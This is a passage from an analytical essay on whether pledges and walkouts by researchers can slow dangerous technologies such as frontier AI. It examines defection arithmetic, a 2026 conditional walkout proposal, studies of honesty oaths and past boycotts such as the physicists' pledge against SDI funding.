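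Some side effects reinforce themselves. A small party that wins more votes looks more electable and so attracts still more votes. In a run on a currency, selling leads to more selling. Glover called these effects spirals and warned that people can seldom tell where one will start or how fast it will go. If a pledge has a public count of signers, that count could plausibly spiral up or down.

He conceded that side effects do not always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other job prospects might influence nobody by refusing, and might then have better reasons to accept. Kagan (2011) later returned to such cases because they trouble people who judge acts purely by their results, even by those people's own standards.

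The claim that somebody else will do the work is also less true than it sounds. Employers normally offer a job first to the applicant they rate highest. If that person refuses, they have to hire somebody they rated lower or leave the post empty for some months. The difference may be trivial for a common skill but large for a rare one. If a laboratory fills the post by hiring from a rival, the rival is now a person short, so the field as a whole loses a worker unless a newcomer enters it. Project Maven shows the limits of this argument, since a whole company, Palantir, was available to take over Google's part.

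Strümke and colleagues want to make it harder to replace developers who refuse work. Like the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, they want AI development to become a profession modeled on medicine. They argue that if one developer refused work that broke the professional code, another member would be very unlikely to take it on. They add that if no company could find developers willing to engage in misconduct, companies would no longer face pressure to match their rivals' misconduct. That condition is very demanding, because a single company with a willing team would break it.

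Others think refusal matters morally whatever its effect. Glover named this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover worried that keeping one's own hands clean may harm other people. In an example he took from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Glover could admire a visitor who simply couldn't do it. He was less sympathetic to one who refused in order to preserve his integrity, knowing that nineteen more people would die.

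This moral dispute may be the most important one for someone deciding whether to sign a pledge, but it has little bearing on whether the pledge will slow a technology. It does affect whether a signer's decision depends on other people. Someone who refuses on principle will stop even if nobody else does, while someone who cares only about results wants to know how many others will stop too.

### The arithmetic of defection

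Even a pledge that people keep very reliably can fail when many groups are able to build the technology. Suppose N teams could each build it, and each independently abstains with probability q. The technology stays unbuilt only if every team abstains, which has probability q^N.

| Chance that each team abstains | Unbuilt with 5 teams | Unbuilt with 10 teams | Unbuilt with 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
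| 90% | 59% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

If 100 teams could build a technology, each would have to abstain with a probability of about 99.3 per cent to give even a 50 per cent chance that all of them would. Pledges therefore look most promising for technologies that only a handful of organisations can afford to build.

If the aim is delay, a pledge can succeed without keeping a technology unbuilt forever. If each of ten teams has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the pledge in any given year, the average wait until one breaks it is about two and a half years. That could be long enough to pass a law. With 100 such teams, at least one would almost certainly break the pledge in the first year.

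Even if 95 per cent of 2,000 qualified people keep their pledge, the remaining 100 can all join the same project, and one adequate team is enough to build the technology. The share of researchers who sign is therefore not the same as q.

Real teams don't decide independently, either. They read the same papers, share the same fears and often answer to the same governments. In the extreme case where they all make the same choice, the technology stays unbuilt with probability q however many teams there are. In a milder case, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the whole field is cautious and each team abstains with probability 99 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that some event makes every team bolder and lowers that probability to 59 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, but the chance that 100 teams all hold back is about 33 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if they decided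 independently. A shared norm can therefore be far more effective than the simple formula suggests.

Racing can have the opposite effect, because each team that abstains leaves a bigger prize for the others and may tempt one of them to go ahead. In the worst case, no two of the ten teams ever defect together. Their 5 per cent chances of defecting then add up to a 50 per cent chance that some team defects, and the chance that the technology stays unbuilt falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

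Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived essentially the same formula for people who all want what is best for everyone, so the result doesn't depend on greed. In their model, each of N agents estimates a project's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines whether the project happens. If the project is actually harmful, and p is the probability that one agent wrongly thinks it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a project whose true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is about 16 per cent, and the chance that at least one agent goes ahead reaches roughly half with only four agents.

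One example is Thomas Austin, who imported a few rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Another is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and vowed to tell no one. He broke his silence when war began because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb.

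Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this situation should be slower to act alone. The agents could pool their information, vote, or demand stronger evidence as the number of other agents grows. In one version of the model, an agent with three peers should go ahead only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. They cite the 1974 halt to gene-splicing experiments as a case in which a field waited for a joint decision.

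They also raise the awkward counterexample of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Many people are glad he did. A reply on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, goes further in its title, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that the curse does not affect all agents, since those who allow for their own fallibility will act more cautiously.

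Researchers can follow the cautious advice by signing a pledge, which commits them in advance not to act on their own optimism. But a pledge restrains only the people who sign it, and the most optimistic researchers have the least reason to sign.

### The problem of going first

Someone who stops alone bears the full loss and may change very little. Strümke and colleagues describe developers who, as members of society, want AI to be ethical but care most about keeping their jobs. Companies have a similar problem with their competitors. Axios called the AI laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down together, but any that slows down alone risks losing to the others.

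A conditional pledge takes effect only if enough others sign, so no one risks stopping alone. Crowdfunding works similarly, since backers pay only if the promises reach a set total. A pledge can also reveal how many colleagues privately share the same concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing Pacing the Frontier: he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate.

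If a pledge takes effect only once enough people have signed, it can reassure the many people who would prefer to stop if others did but aren't sure that they will. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, each person does best by carrying on while everybody else stops. A threshold doesn't remove that temptation, so signers may break their word as soon as the pledge takes effect.

The blogger Scott Alexander seems to have preferences of this second kind. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first, and a pause among the companies most concerned about safety second. He opposes "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), in which employees who think their company is being reckless quit at once and take their concerns to the media and governments. According to Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*,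 Alexander wants to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead for safety work. Buterin thinks this plan amounts in practice to trying to win the race. The argument for the plan is also the chemical-weapons scientist's excuse applied to whole companies, with the added claim that the replacement would be less careful.

Pausing first may be more feasible than the simple dilemma implies. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company could pause on its own terms, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed. He also argues that conditional promises are not always easier to get, because a company that agrees to pause if others do must later judge from ambiguous evidence whether they have, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. However, *Employee Incentives Make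 AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that employees of a paused laboratory may leave and speed up its competitors' work.

Irving's objection is weaker against a pledge by individuals, because the number of signatures is unambiguous. The objection applies again once the count reaches the threshold, because each signer then has to find out whether the others have actually stopped work.

### The walkout proposal of May 2026

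The most detailed plan for a conditional pledge in AI appeared on LessWrong in May 2026. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes first surveying employees of the leading laboratories on whether they would publicly sign some version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. The plan calls for a website to collect signatures only if enough of them would accept a version.

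Signers would promise to "walk away" from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and provisionally names seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could walk away by taking unpaid leave or a holiday, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety research.

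Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names confidential until the pledge took effect. It would publish running totals with the companies disguised, for example 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". Outsiders could see how many people were willing to make a sacrifice, and signers would know when to start preparing. Signers could revoke their pledge if their circumstances changed, and would have to if they left the laboratory.

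Requiring N signers at every laboratory protects each group from stopping while its rivals carry on, but it also gives each laboratory's staff a veto. Bostrom and colleagues describe such cases as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since a single holdout can spoil something that needs everyone. If each of seven laboratories had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance of a walkout would be about 21 per cent. According to the proposal, Chinese researchers would face government scrutiny and perhaps consequences beyond losing a job, so the odds for some laboratories may be much lower. The proposal leaves open whether a version without Chinese researchers would still be worthwhile.

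The direct effect of a walkout would probably be small. Suppose 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers walked out for three months. If researchers are interchangeable, the laboratory would lose as much work as it would by closing for about nine days. It would lose more if the 100 held key positions, and less if researchers' power to slow the work is waning, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests it may be. The plan relies at least as much on public attention, and the reasoning is that willingness to make a personal sacrifice is stronger evidence of concern than another open letter.

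According to the proposal, the pledge would help even if it never took effect, because researchers' reluctance to sign would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That seems too convenient, since a company could cite the same low number of signatures as evidence that its staff weren't very worried. A low number might also discourage others from signing, creating the kind of downward spiral Glover described.

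Letting signers withdraw creates another difficulty. Signing commits them to little while the total is far from N, but as it gets close, they face actually having to leave. Some would presumably withdraw at that point, so the early totals would overstate how many people were prepared to leave. Without a right to withdraw, though, few people would sign a pledge that might take effect years later, when they had a new baby or a visa application under way.

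The proposal lists many barriers. Researchers who walk out could lose their jobs, and some may lack the savings to go without pay. Those on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Some researchers don't think their work is dangerous, or doubt that a walkout would achieve anything. The organisers would need a university or similar partner to approve the survey's ethics. They would also have to verify where researchers work without employers finding out, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address.

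The length of the walkout matters too. A commenter in May estimated that the laboratories he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders. If so, and if those laboratories kept working, the leaders would keep some of their lead after a one-month stoppage but lose it during a year-long one. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, suggested a strike of two weeks to a month in November, partly because he thought the next 6 to 12 months might be the last chance to hold one. His strikers would include researchers in government and non-profit organisations, and would spend the time lobbying for an international pause. Unlike the May proposal, his has no numerical trigger, so it doesn't specify how anyone would know that enough colleagues were joining.

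### Threshold pledges and strikes in practice

Academics have tried nearly the same mechanism on a much less dangerous problem, which is how to leave expensive commercial journals. Researchers who want to leave fear that moving alone will hurt their careers. Free Our Knowledge asked for 3,800 Australian dollars to build a platform for a simultaneous "strike". Academics would register their intention to publish in open-access journals and, once enough had signed, boycott commercial publishers together. According to Project Free Our Knowledge, pledges stay inactive, and anonymous if the signer wishes, until support in a field reaches its threshold. The site then lists the signers and directs them to act together.

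The organisers later made smaller requests and set thresholds of around 100 pledges, which they hoped would be easier to reach. *An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* (2023) describes a campaign, begun at the Brainhack 2021 meeting, that asked neuroscientists to share their research code once enough colleagues had agreed. It is unclear whether any of the conditional campaigns reached its threshold, or whether the signers then kept their promises.

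Unconditional pledges have continued alongside conditional ones. The Taper's *New OA Pledge* (2020) calls the Cost of Knowledge, a boycott of the publisher Elsevier, perhaps the most famous academic example, but says that such boycotts coordinate leaving the old journals without coordinating where everyone should go. Some later organisers have asked for very little. Trentacosti (2024), in *Pledging to sustainable open access in the field of cognitive sciences*, reported that one group of cognitive scientists wanted colleagues to publish a single article in five years in journals that charge neither readers nor authors.

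This experience is mildly discouraging for an AI walkout. A neuroscientist who shares code loses some time and perhaps suffers some embarrassment, and organisers still thought it wise to start with about 100 people. An engineer who walks out could lose their job and the right to stay in the country. But AI organisers would need to reach only a few companies, where staff see each other every day and many believe that far more is at stake than journal prices.

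Industrial strikes are an older and better-tested form of conditional action, as Project Free Our Knowledge points out. *What if AI safety employees unionised* examines whether AI researchers could use this model and finds several obstacles in American law. Unions can bargain over pay and conditions but generally not over business strategy. Supervisors, who probably include many team leaders, cannot join. Employers may permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, so replaceability would remain a problem.

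The post therefore suggests a contract under which employees would resign together if their company crossed agreed red lines. The company's conduct would trigger the resignations, but the strength of the threat would still depend on how many employees had signed. A third party could keep the names secret, tell the employer the number and perhaps judge whether the company had crossed a line. The post says a company that cared little about safety would probably look for loopholes in the wording. It also says people probably wouldn't give up millions of dollars in unvested shares over anything but a very serious breach, and by then resigning might come too late. One commenter replied that ordinary union contracts already address some of these problems through strike funds, negotiated severance and protection for unvested shares. The commenter added that staff at DeepMind in London had begun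 to consider "research strikes".

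## Do people who take an oath behave differently?

The number of signers matters little if they drop the pledge as soon as it becomes inconvenient. No published experiment has tested whether engineers keep a pledge not to build a dangerous technology, so the evidence comes from studies of honesty oaths in games with small prizes, an oath that Dutch law requires bankers to take, and scientists' promises to avoid certain journals.

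Some people who keep a pledge would have behaved the same way without it. A pacifist who signs a pledge against weapons work would probably have avoided such work anyway, so the fact that she avoids it isn't evidence that signing changed her behavior. To measure the effect of an oath, researchers need a similar group of people who didn't take it, and the best way to get one is to decide at random who takes the oath.

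### Twenty-one oaths in a tax game

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath in an online game about paying tax, played by 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. A group of 44 researchers proposed and selected the wordings.

Players earned money by sorting numbers into odd and even. They got a penny for every second left on the clock, which came to 49 pence on average. They then reported their earnings and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. A player who had earned a pound kept 65 pence after an honest report, or the whole pound after reporting zero earnings. The experimenters knew what everyone had earned but punished nobody for lying.

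Players who took no oath reported 82.3 per cent of their income on average, compared with 86.2 per cent across all the oaths. Ten of the 21 wordings had a statistically clear effect, raising compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives results for every wording, and the table shows a selection.

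| What the oath added to a plain promise of honesty | Income reported | Tax lost | Players who under-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No oath) | 82.3% | 21.9% | 31.3% |
| Nothing: the plain promise | 85.0% | 18.1% | 27.5% |
| The exact act: reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| A statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 12.0% | 21.5% |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 17.9% | 27.8% |
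| Swearing "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| A wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 21.2% | 28.8% |

In the most effective oath, players declared that they would be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", and the share of tax lost fell by almost half. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little or nothing. Zickfeld and colleagues think a specific oath works because it removes ambiguity. According to the theory they draw on, people cheat when they can justify it and still think well of themselves, and an oath that names the act leaves them fewer excuses.

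This gives some reason to prefer pledges that name a weapon to promises to be a responsible scientist. It also suggests that a word like "support", in the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, leaves too much room for interpretation. But the ranking is tentative, because none of the 20 more elaborate oaths beat the plain one by a margin that survived a correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also didn't test whether the same sentences would have worked as reminders, without a promise. Players who read that misreporting is forbidden learned a rule as well as making a promise, and either could have changed their behavior.

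Experts were poor judges of wording. Before seeing the results, the researchers on the project, outside behavioural scientists, finance professionals and laypeople predicted how well each oath would do. No group correctly predicted which oath would work best. The correlation between the project members' predictions and the results was 0.07, which is practically zero and no better than the laypeople's 0.18. The project members were much better than laypeople at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 3.5 percentage points compared with 8.8. Most pledges by scientists are written by a small committee that debates the text and then publishes it, and there is little reason to think that such committees choose wording better.

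The timing of the oath made a small difference. Players who swore just before reporting their income declared 87.4 per cent of it, compared with 85.0 per cent for those who swore at the start, a few minutes earlier. Zickfeld and colleagues consider the gap too small to matter in practice, but they also say it raises the question of how long an oath's effect lasts. The answer is important for a promise meant to cover a career.

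Other experiments mostly find that oaths help a little. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 results, which Zickfeld and colleagues cite, found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. The effect in the tax game was 0.09 for all oaths together and 0.20 for the best one. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of studies with an overall effect of 0.13, including one study in which people who took the oath cheated more. Young (2025) points out in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that people who file a British tax return must already tick a box declaring it honest, and evasion still costs the government an estimated £5 billion a year.

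### The Dutch banker's oath

After financial scandals in several countries damaged trust in banks, the Netherlands became the first country to require an ethics oath in finance by law. From 2013, the rule applied only to board members (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2021, *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*). Since January 2015, it has covered every employee in the sector.

Employees swear and sign the oath at a ceremony that their employer arranges, and may choose a religious or a secular ending. The oath contains eight promises. Bankers promise to work ethically and with care, to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and in doing so to "make the customer's interests central". They also promise to obey the law, keep confidences, not abuse their knowledge, act openly, and try to improve trust in the financial sector. Most of this is as vague as the scientists'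 oaths of the 1980s, though the clause about customers at least makes clear whose interests come first.

Unlike those scientists, bankers answer to an independent body, the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement. Each employee is personally responsible for keeping the oath, and the foundation rules on complaints against them. Rulings are rare. Weitzel and Kirchler counted 3 in 2016, 11 in 2017, 24 in 2018 and 21 in 2019, when about 87,000 bank employees were under oath. This is an average of roughly one ruling a year for every 5,900 employees.

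Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in a later version of *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested how sworn bankers behave when they don't know that anyone is watching. They sent 51 professional auditors to 201 bank branches between August 2019 and March 2020. Each auditor posed as a customer who was considering a loan to buy an €8,000 car but had €12,000 in savings and no plans for it. According to a Dutch budgeting institute's calculator, such a person should keep €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to pay for the car. A loan would therefore have gained the bank a new borrower but cost the customer unnecessary interest and fees.

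In a third of the visits the auditor presented only this story, and 46.3 per cent of the advisers mainly recommended the loan. In another third the auditor first mentioned having heard that bank employees take an oath, and asked what it was for. In that group, 29.9 per cent mainly recommended the loan. In the remaining visits the auditor complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this one protected clients' interests, without mentioning the oath. The share there was 35.8 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from the first group's.

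The drop of 16 percentage points after a question about the oath is substantial, but it measures the effect of a reminder. Every adviser in the study had already sworn the oath, and nearly half of those who weren't reminded of it pushed a loan that the customer didn't need. Because the oath is compulsory, there were no unsworn Dutch advisers to compare them with. Even more advisers might have pushed the loan if they hadn't sworn the oath, but the study doesn't show whether swearing it made bankers more honest.

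Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests, since only the question about the oath had a significant effect. The numbers are too small to support this conclusion with much confidence. Advisers recommended the loan in 20 of 67 visits after one kind of question and in 24 of 67 after the other.

The reminder also did not turn many advisers into advocates for the customer. On a scale from −6, for advice strongly in favour of using savings, to +6, for advice strongly in favour of the loan, the average hardly moved, from −0.36 to −0.55. The share of advisers who favoured neither option grew from 4.5 to 17.9 per cent, apparently because some stopped promoting the loan and hedged instead.

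Dutch policy experts had expected a much larger effect. Before the results came out, 122 of them, from the central bank, the financial regulator, ministries and similar bodies, predicted the results, with a cash prize for accuracy. They thought that mentioning the oath would cut the share of advisers pushing the loan from 63.1 to 36.9 per cent. On the 12-point scale they expected a shift of about 1.5 points, around eight times the actual one. They also expected the question about clients' interests to work nearly as well. A representative sample of 502 working people, standing in for bank customers, made more accurate predictions on most of these points. The experts expected worse behaviour from bankers than the study found, and a larger effect from reminders.

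It is also unclear why the reminder worked. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals. About a quarter thought that hearing about the oath made advisers feel a moral obligation, and slightly fewer thought it just reminded them to act in the customer's interest. But half favoured explanations unrelated to conscience, with 30 per cent saying that a customer who mentions the oath sounds like someone who might file a complaint, and 20 per cent that such a customer seems harder to fool.

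### Who knows about the promise

A laboratory experiment in Lyon helps to separate the effects of conscience from those of reputation. In *Why do oaths work?*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) had students play advisers and investors. Each adviser saw three cards, any of which might show a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor then decided whether to invest, and won if a card drawn at random from the three had a star. The adviser earned 230 tokens if the investor went ahead and 30 otherwise, regardless of how the investment turned out, and so had a financial incentive to exaggerate. The players changed partners after each of the 18 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge.

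Without an oath, about 10 per cent of advisers told the truth every time. When advisers had to swear to be honest and the investors knew it, about 75 per cent did. When advisers swore the same oath but knew that the investors were unaware of it, about 40 per cent did. Roughly half of the oath's effect therefore depended on the investors knowing about it. Kingsuwankul and colleagues attribute the rest to how advisers saw themselves, or to how they thought an outside observer, such as the experimenter or God, would see them.

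The effect was far larger than in the tax game, even though these advisers swore "upon my honor", a phrase that made almost no difference there. One reason is that nearly 70 per cent of the taxpayers were honest without any oath, which left less dishonesty to remove. The advisers were also cheating a person in the same session, whereas the taxpayers were shortchanging a charity from home, so an oath's wording may matter less than who would be cheated.

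If an oath works largely because other people know about it, low public awareness weakens the Dutch banker's oath. Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed 198 residents of the Netherlands, and almost half either hadn't heard of the oath or thought it unlikely that one existed. People with a financial adviser were no better informed. An adviser who pushes an unnecessary loan can therefore assume that the customer probably doesn't know of any promise. The auditors who asked about the oath showed that they knew of it, which may be partly why their question worked.

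The oath has not much increased trust in banks either. In the same survey, 69 per cent said that people in general can be trusted, but only about 18 per cent said this about bankers. Those who knew of the oath trusted bankers somewhat more, though trusting people may also be more likely to notice such things. In Lyon, investors relied on experience. Some dealt with honest advisers without knowing that the advisers had sworn an oath, and by the end they invested about as often as investors who did know. Others knew about the oath but received mostly exaggerated announcements, and they ended up behaving much like investors whose advisers had sworn nothing.

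The most encouraging evidence from working life concerns chief financial officers (CFOs). The Netherlands introduced an integrity pledge for holders of its professional accounting degree, some of whom are CFOs. According to Kingsuwankul and colleagues, a 2023 study by Heese and others found that discretionary accruals fell at firms whose CFO had taken the pledge, relative to firms whose CFO was not subject to it. These accruals are accounting entries that rest on management's judgement, and managers can use them to make profits look better than they are. The CFOs were doing their real jobs, with real money involved, and there was a comparison group, which the banker's oath lacks. The evidence is still indirect, because lower accruals could reflect more honest accounts or greater caution among accountants who now have a pledge to break.

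### Scientists' promises to shun journals

The Cost of Knowledge, a boycott of the publisher Elsevier, is one promise of refusal by scientists that outsiders can check against a public record. Researchers began signing it in 2012, after a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Nearly 16,000 had signed within about four years, and more than 80 per cent of them pledged not to publish in Elsevier's journals.

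*On the Cost of Knowledge* (Heyman, Moors and Storms, 2016) examined the later publications of chemists and psychologists who had pledged not to publish with Elsevier, about 500 in each field. Of the whole sample, 23 per cent had published with Elsevier after signing, 37 per cent had published only elsewhere, 19 per cent had apparently published nothing, and 21 per cent could not be identified. Among the signers found to have published, 38 per cent had broken the pledge within four years.

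Heyman and colleagues warn against taking this figure at face value, and some of their reasons are good. A junior co-author may have no say in where a paper goes, and a few signers had made an exception for that when they signed. Others may not have known that Elsevier owned a particular journal, such as *Cell*. Chemists who signed were more often neither first nor last author, which may help to explain why 29 per cent of them had published with Elsevier, compared with 17 per cent of the psychologists. On the other hand, the count leaves out signers' papers that Elsevier journals rejected, and Heyman and colleagues gave signers the benefit of the doubt when the dates were unclear.

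The figure also covers only four years. If signers kept lapsing at the same rate, only about 30 per cent would still be keeping the promise after ten years. The actual share would probably be higher, because those who have kept it for four years are likely to be more determined than those who lapsed.

Some signers surely changed their behaviour, but the count doesn't show how many. That would require knowing how often similar chemists and psychologists who never signed published with Elsevier over the same years. A signer who sent Elsevier one paper instead of five also counts as having broken the promise, although Elsevier lost most of her work.

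Soon after the boycott began, Elsevier withdrew its support for an American bill to restrict open access. The editors of its linguistics journal *Lingua* resigned together and founded a rival. Heyman and colleagues thought further change was unlikely unless bigger organisations backed it. They pointed to the association of Dutch universities, which called in 2015 for editors to resign and soon reached a deal with Elsevier on open access, though critics thought it was a poor deal. Heyman and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 researchers worldwide were keeping the promise, "a drop in the ocean" compared with everyone who publishes.

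In 2018, machine-learning researchers made a similar promise not to submit papers to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, review for it or edit it. Springer Nature had announced the journal, which would charge for access, in a field whose main journals and conferences were free to readers and authors. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) quotes a report in *Science* that about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, had signed by mid-May. Twenty-three of them worked at DeepMind, according to unnamed sources cited in The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018).

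The journal launched in January 2019 as planned and is still publishing. It now lets authors pay to make their papers free to read, but the signers' petition objected to author fees too. Nobody seems to have checked the signers' publications as Heyman and colleagues did for Elsevier, so it is unknown how many kept their word. Other researchers could have written for the journal while several thousand signers stayed away, just as Palantir took over Google's part of Project Maven, so the journal's survival isn't evidence that the signers broke their pledge.

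This should have been an easy promise to keep. A machine-learning researcher who avoided one new journal could still publish in all of the field's established outlets, while a chemist who avoids Elsevier gives up many journals that hiring committees may care about. If anyone measures compliance, a high rate would be weak evidence that people keep harder promises, but a low rate would be a reason to doubt that they do.

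### From small promises to a career

The average player in the tax game stood to gain about 17 pence by lying. An engineer who keeps a pledge not to build may have to turn down or leave a job, and may face that choice repeatedly for decades. Zickfeld and colleagues say it is unclear whether their oaths would work even on a real tax return, where the sums are larger. The Elsevier boycott is a closer match, since keeping that promise could harm a career over several years. But a chemist who kept it could continue the same research in the same post.

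Another difficulty is that people can find excuses for breaking a pledge. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes an experiment in which business trainees could sign an oath before sending messages to another player. Dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 per cent, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The oath reduced selfish lies, told at the other player's expense, much more than lies that left both players better off. Many engineers at AI companies believe that their work will benefit nearly everyone, or that a less careful company would otherwise do it. To someone who thinks this way, breaking a pledge would feel more like a lie that benefits both players.

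A pledge not to build does have advantages over an honesty oath. Its signers are volunteers, who presumably care more about the issue than people who click through an online study. Breaches can also be much easier to see. An adviser can nudge customers towards loans for years without anybody noticing, but colleagues will hear when a prominent signer joins a missile company. If the Lyon result carries over, organisers should publish the names and tell signers' colleagues about the pledge. The walkout proposal of May 2026 would keep names confidential until enough people had signed, which protects signers from their employers but gives up some of the social pressure to stay in.

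The Dutch audit suggests that organisers should also remind people of their promise, ideally just before they make the relevant decision. A pledge signed at graduation may have little effect on someone considering a job offer ten years later. It might have more if a fellow signer sent them a note that week, although no one has tried this with engineers.

Even if a fairly large share of signers broke their promise, most pledges would be limited more by how easily employers can replace the people who leave. In the earlier made-up example, a pledge that 80 per cent of signers kept left the project short of 12 per cent of its engineers. If only 62 per cent kept their word, as among the Elsevier signers who published, the shortfall would be about 9 per cent. If 80 per cent kept their word but employers could replace nine in ten of those who left, instead of half, the shortfall would be 2.4 per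 cent.

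## Did physicists who refused weapons work slow it down?

The best test of whether refusal slows a weapon is American physicists' boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1985 and 1986. Thousands of them pledged not to take the programme's money, officials reported how many other people were still applying for it, and Congress set the budget each year. SDI fell well behind its sponsors' plans, but it was short of money, and there is little sign that it was ever short of physicists.

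Refusals by individuals had even less visible effect. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physicist Leo Szilard and a handful of others moved into biology, medicine and similar fields after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most of their colleagues stayed, and the United States went on to build the hydrogen bomb.

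### The pledge against Star Wars money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Two years later David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign to refuse the programme's grants, and scientists at the University of Illinois joined them. In an early version of their text, printed in Physics Today, the campaigners wrote that SDI depended "crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", so if they were right, enough refusals would stop the work.

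The fuller version of the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, relies instead on the worry about lending universities' names to the programme. Its signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", promised neither to seek nor to take its money, and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting it. By this reasoning, the pledge could succeed even if others took every grant the signers refused. *Interface with the Public*, the society's ethics guidance, makes the same point by noting that scientists who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so without saying so.

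The pledge spread quickly through the best departments and won over a majority of the leading people in physics, which few pledges by scientists have ever done in their field. By October 1985, 75 per cent of Princeton's physics faculty and 60 per cent of its mathematicians had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that on 13 May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

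### Ten applicants for each grant

The programme's chief scientist, James Ionson, told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would have no impact because most signers worked in fields that were "not germane" to SDI. A spokesman, Colonel Leon DeLorme, added that scientists had sent the programme's university division 3,000 unsolicited proposals since the start of 1986, all for basic research. The division could fund 10 per cent of them.

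That works out at about 300 grants, so more than 2,700 of the 3,000 applicants would have had to drop out before any money went unspent. They applied after the boycott had been running for most of a year, so the 3,000 already excludes the people who had refused. DeLorme had an obvious reason to advertise the programme's popularity, and he didn't say how many of the proposals were good. But if only one in five deserved money, the office would still have had two good proposals for every grant.

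The boycott could have lowered the quality of the research even if every grant was still awarded. Suppose the signers would otherwise have submitted another 3,000 proposals, which is a generous guess, and that the merit of proposals follows the same bell curve in both groups. Picking the best 300 from 3,000 instead of from 6,000 would lower the average merit of the funded work by about 0.3 standard deviations. Most research managers would regret that loss but would be unlikely to cancel a programme over it. The loss would be greater if the signers were markedly better than the people who applied, as some probably were, given how many worked in top departments.

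Nobody seems to have compared the signers' specialities with the programme's research, so it is hard to tell whether they were better at what SDI needed, or to check Ionson's remark. About 43 per cent of the signers were graduate students, and the American Physical Society asks in its guidance whether it is misleading for a student on somebody else's grant to renounce money that she had no plans to seek. But opposition was also strong among senior scientists who knew the subject. Bridger cites a 1986 poll of more than 450 National Academy of Sciences members in fields relevant to SDI, over 80 per cent of whom opposed it.

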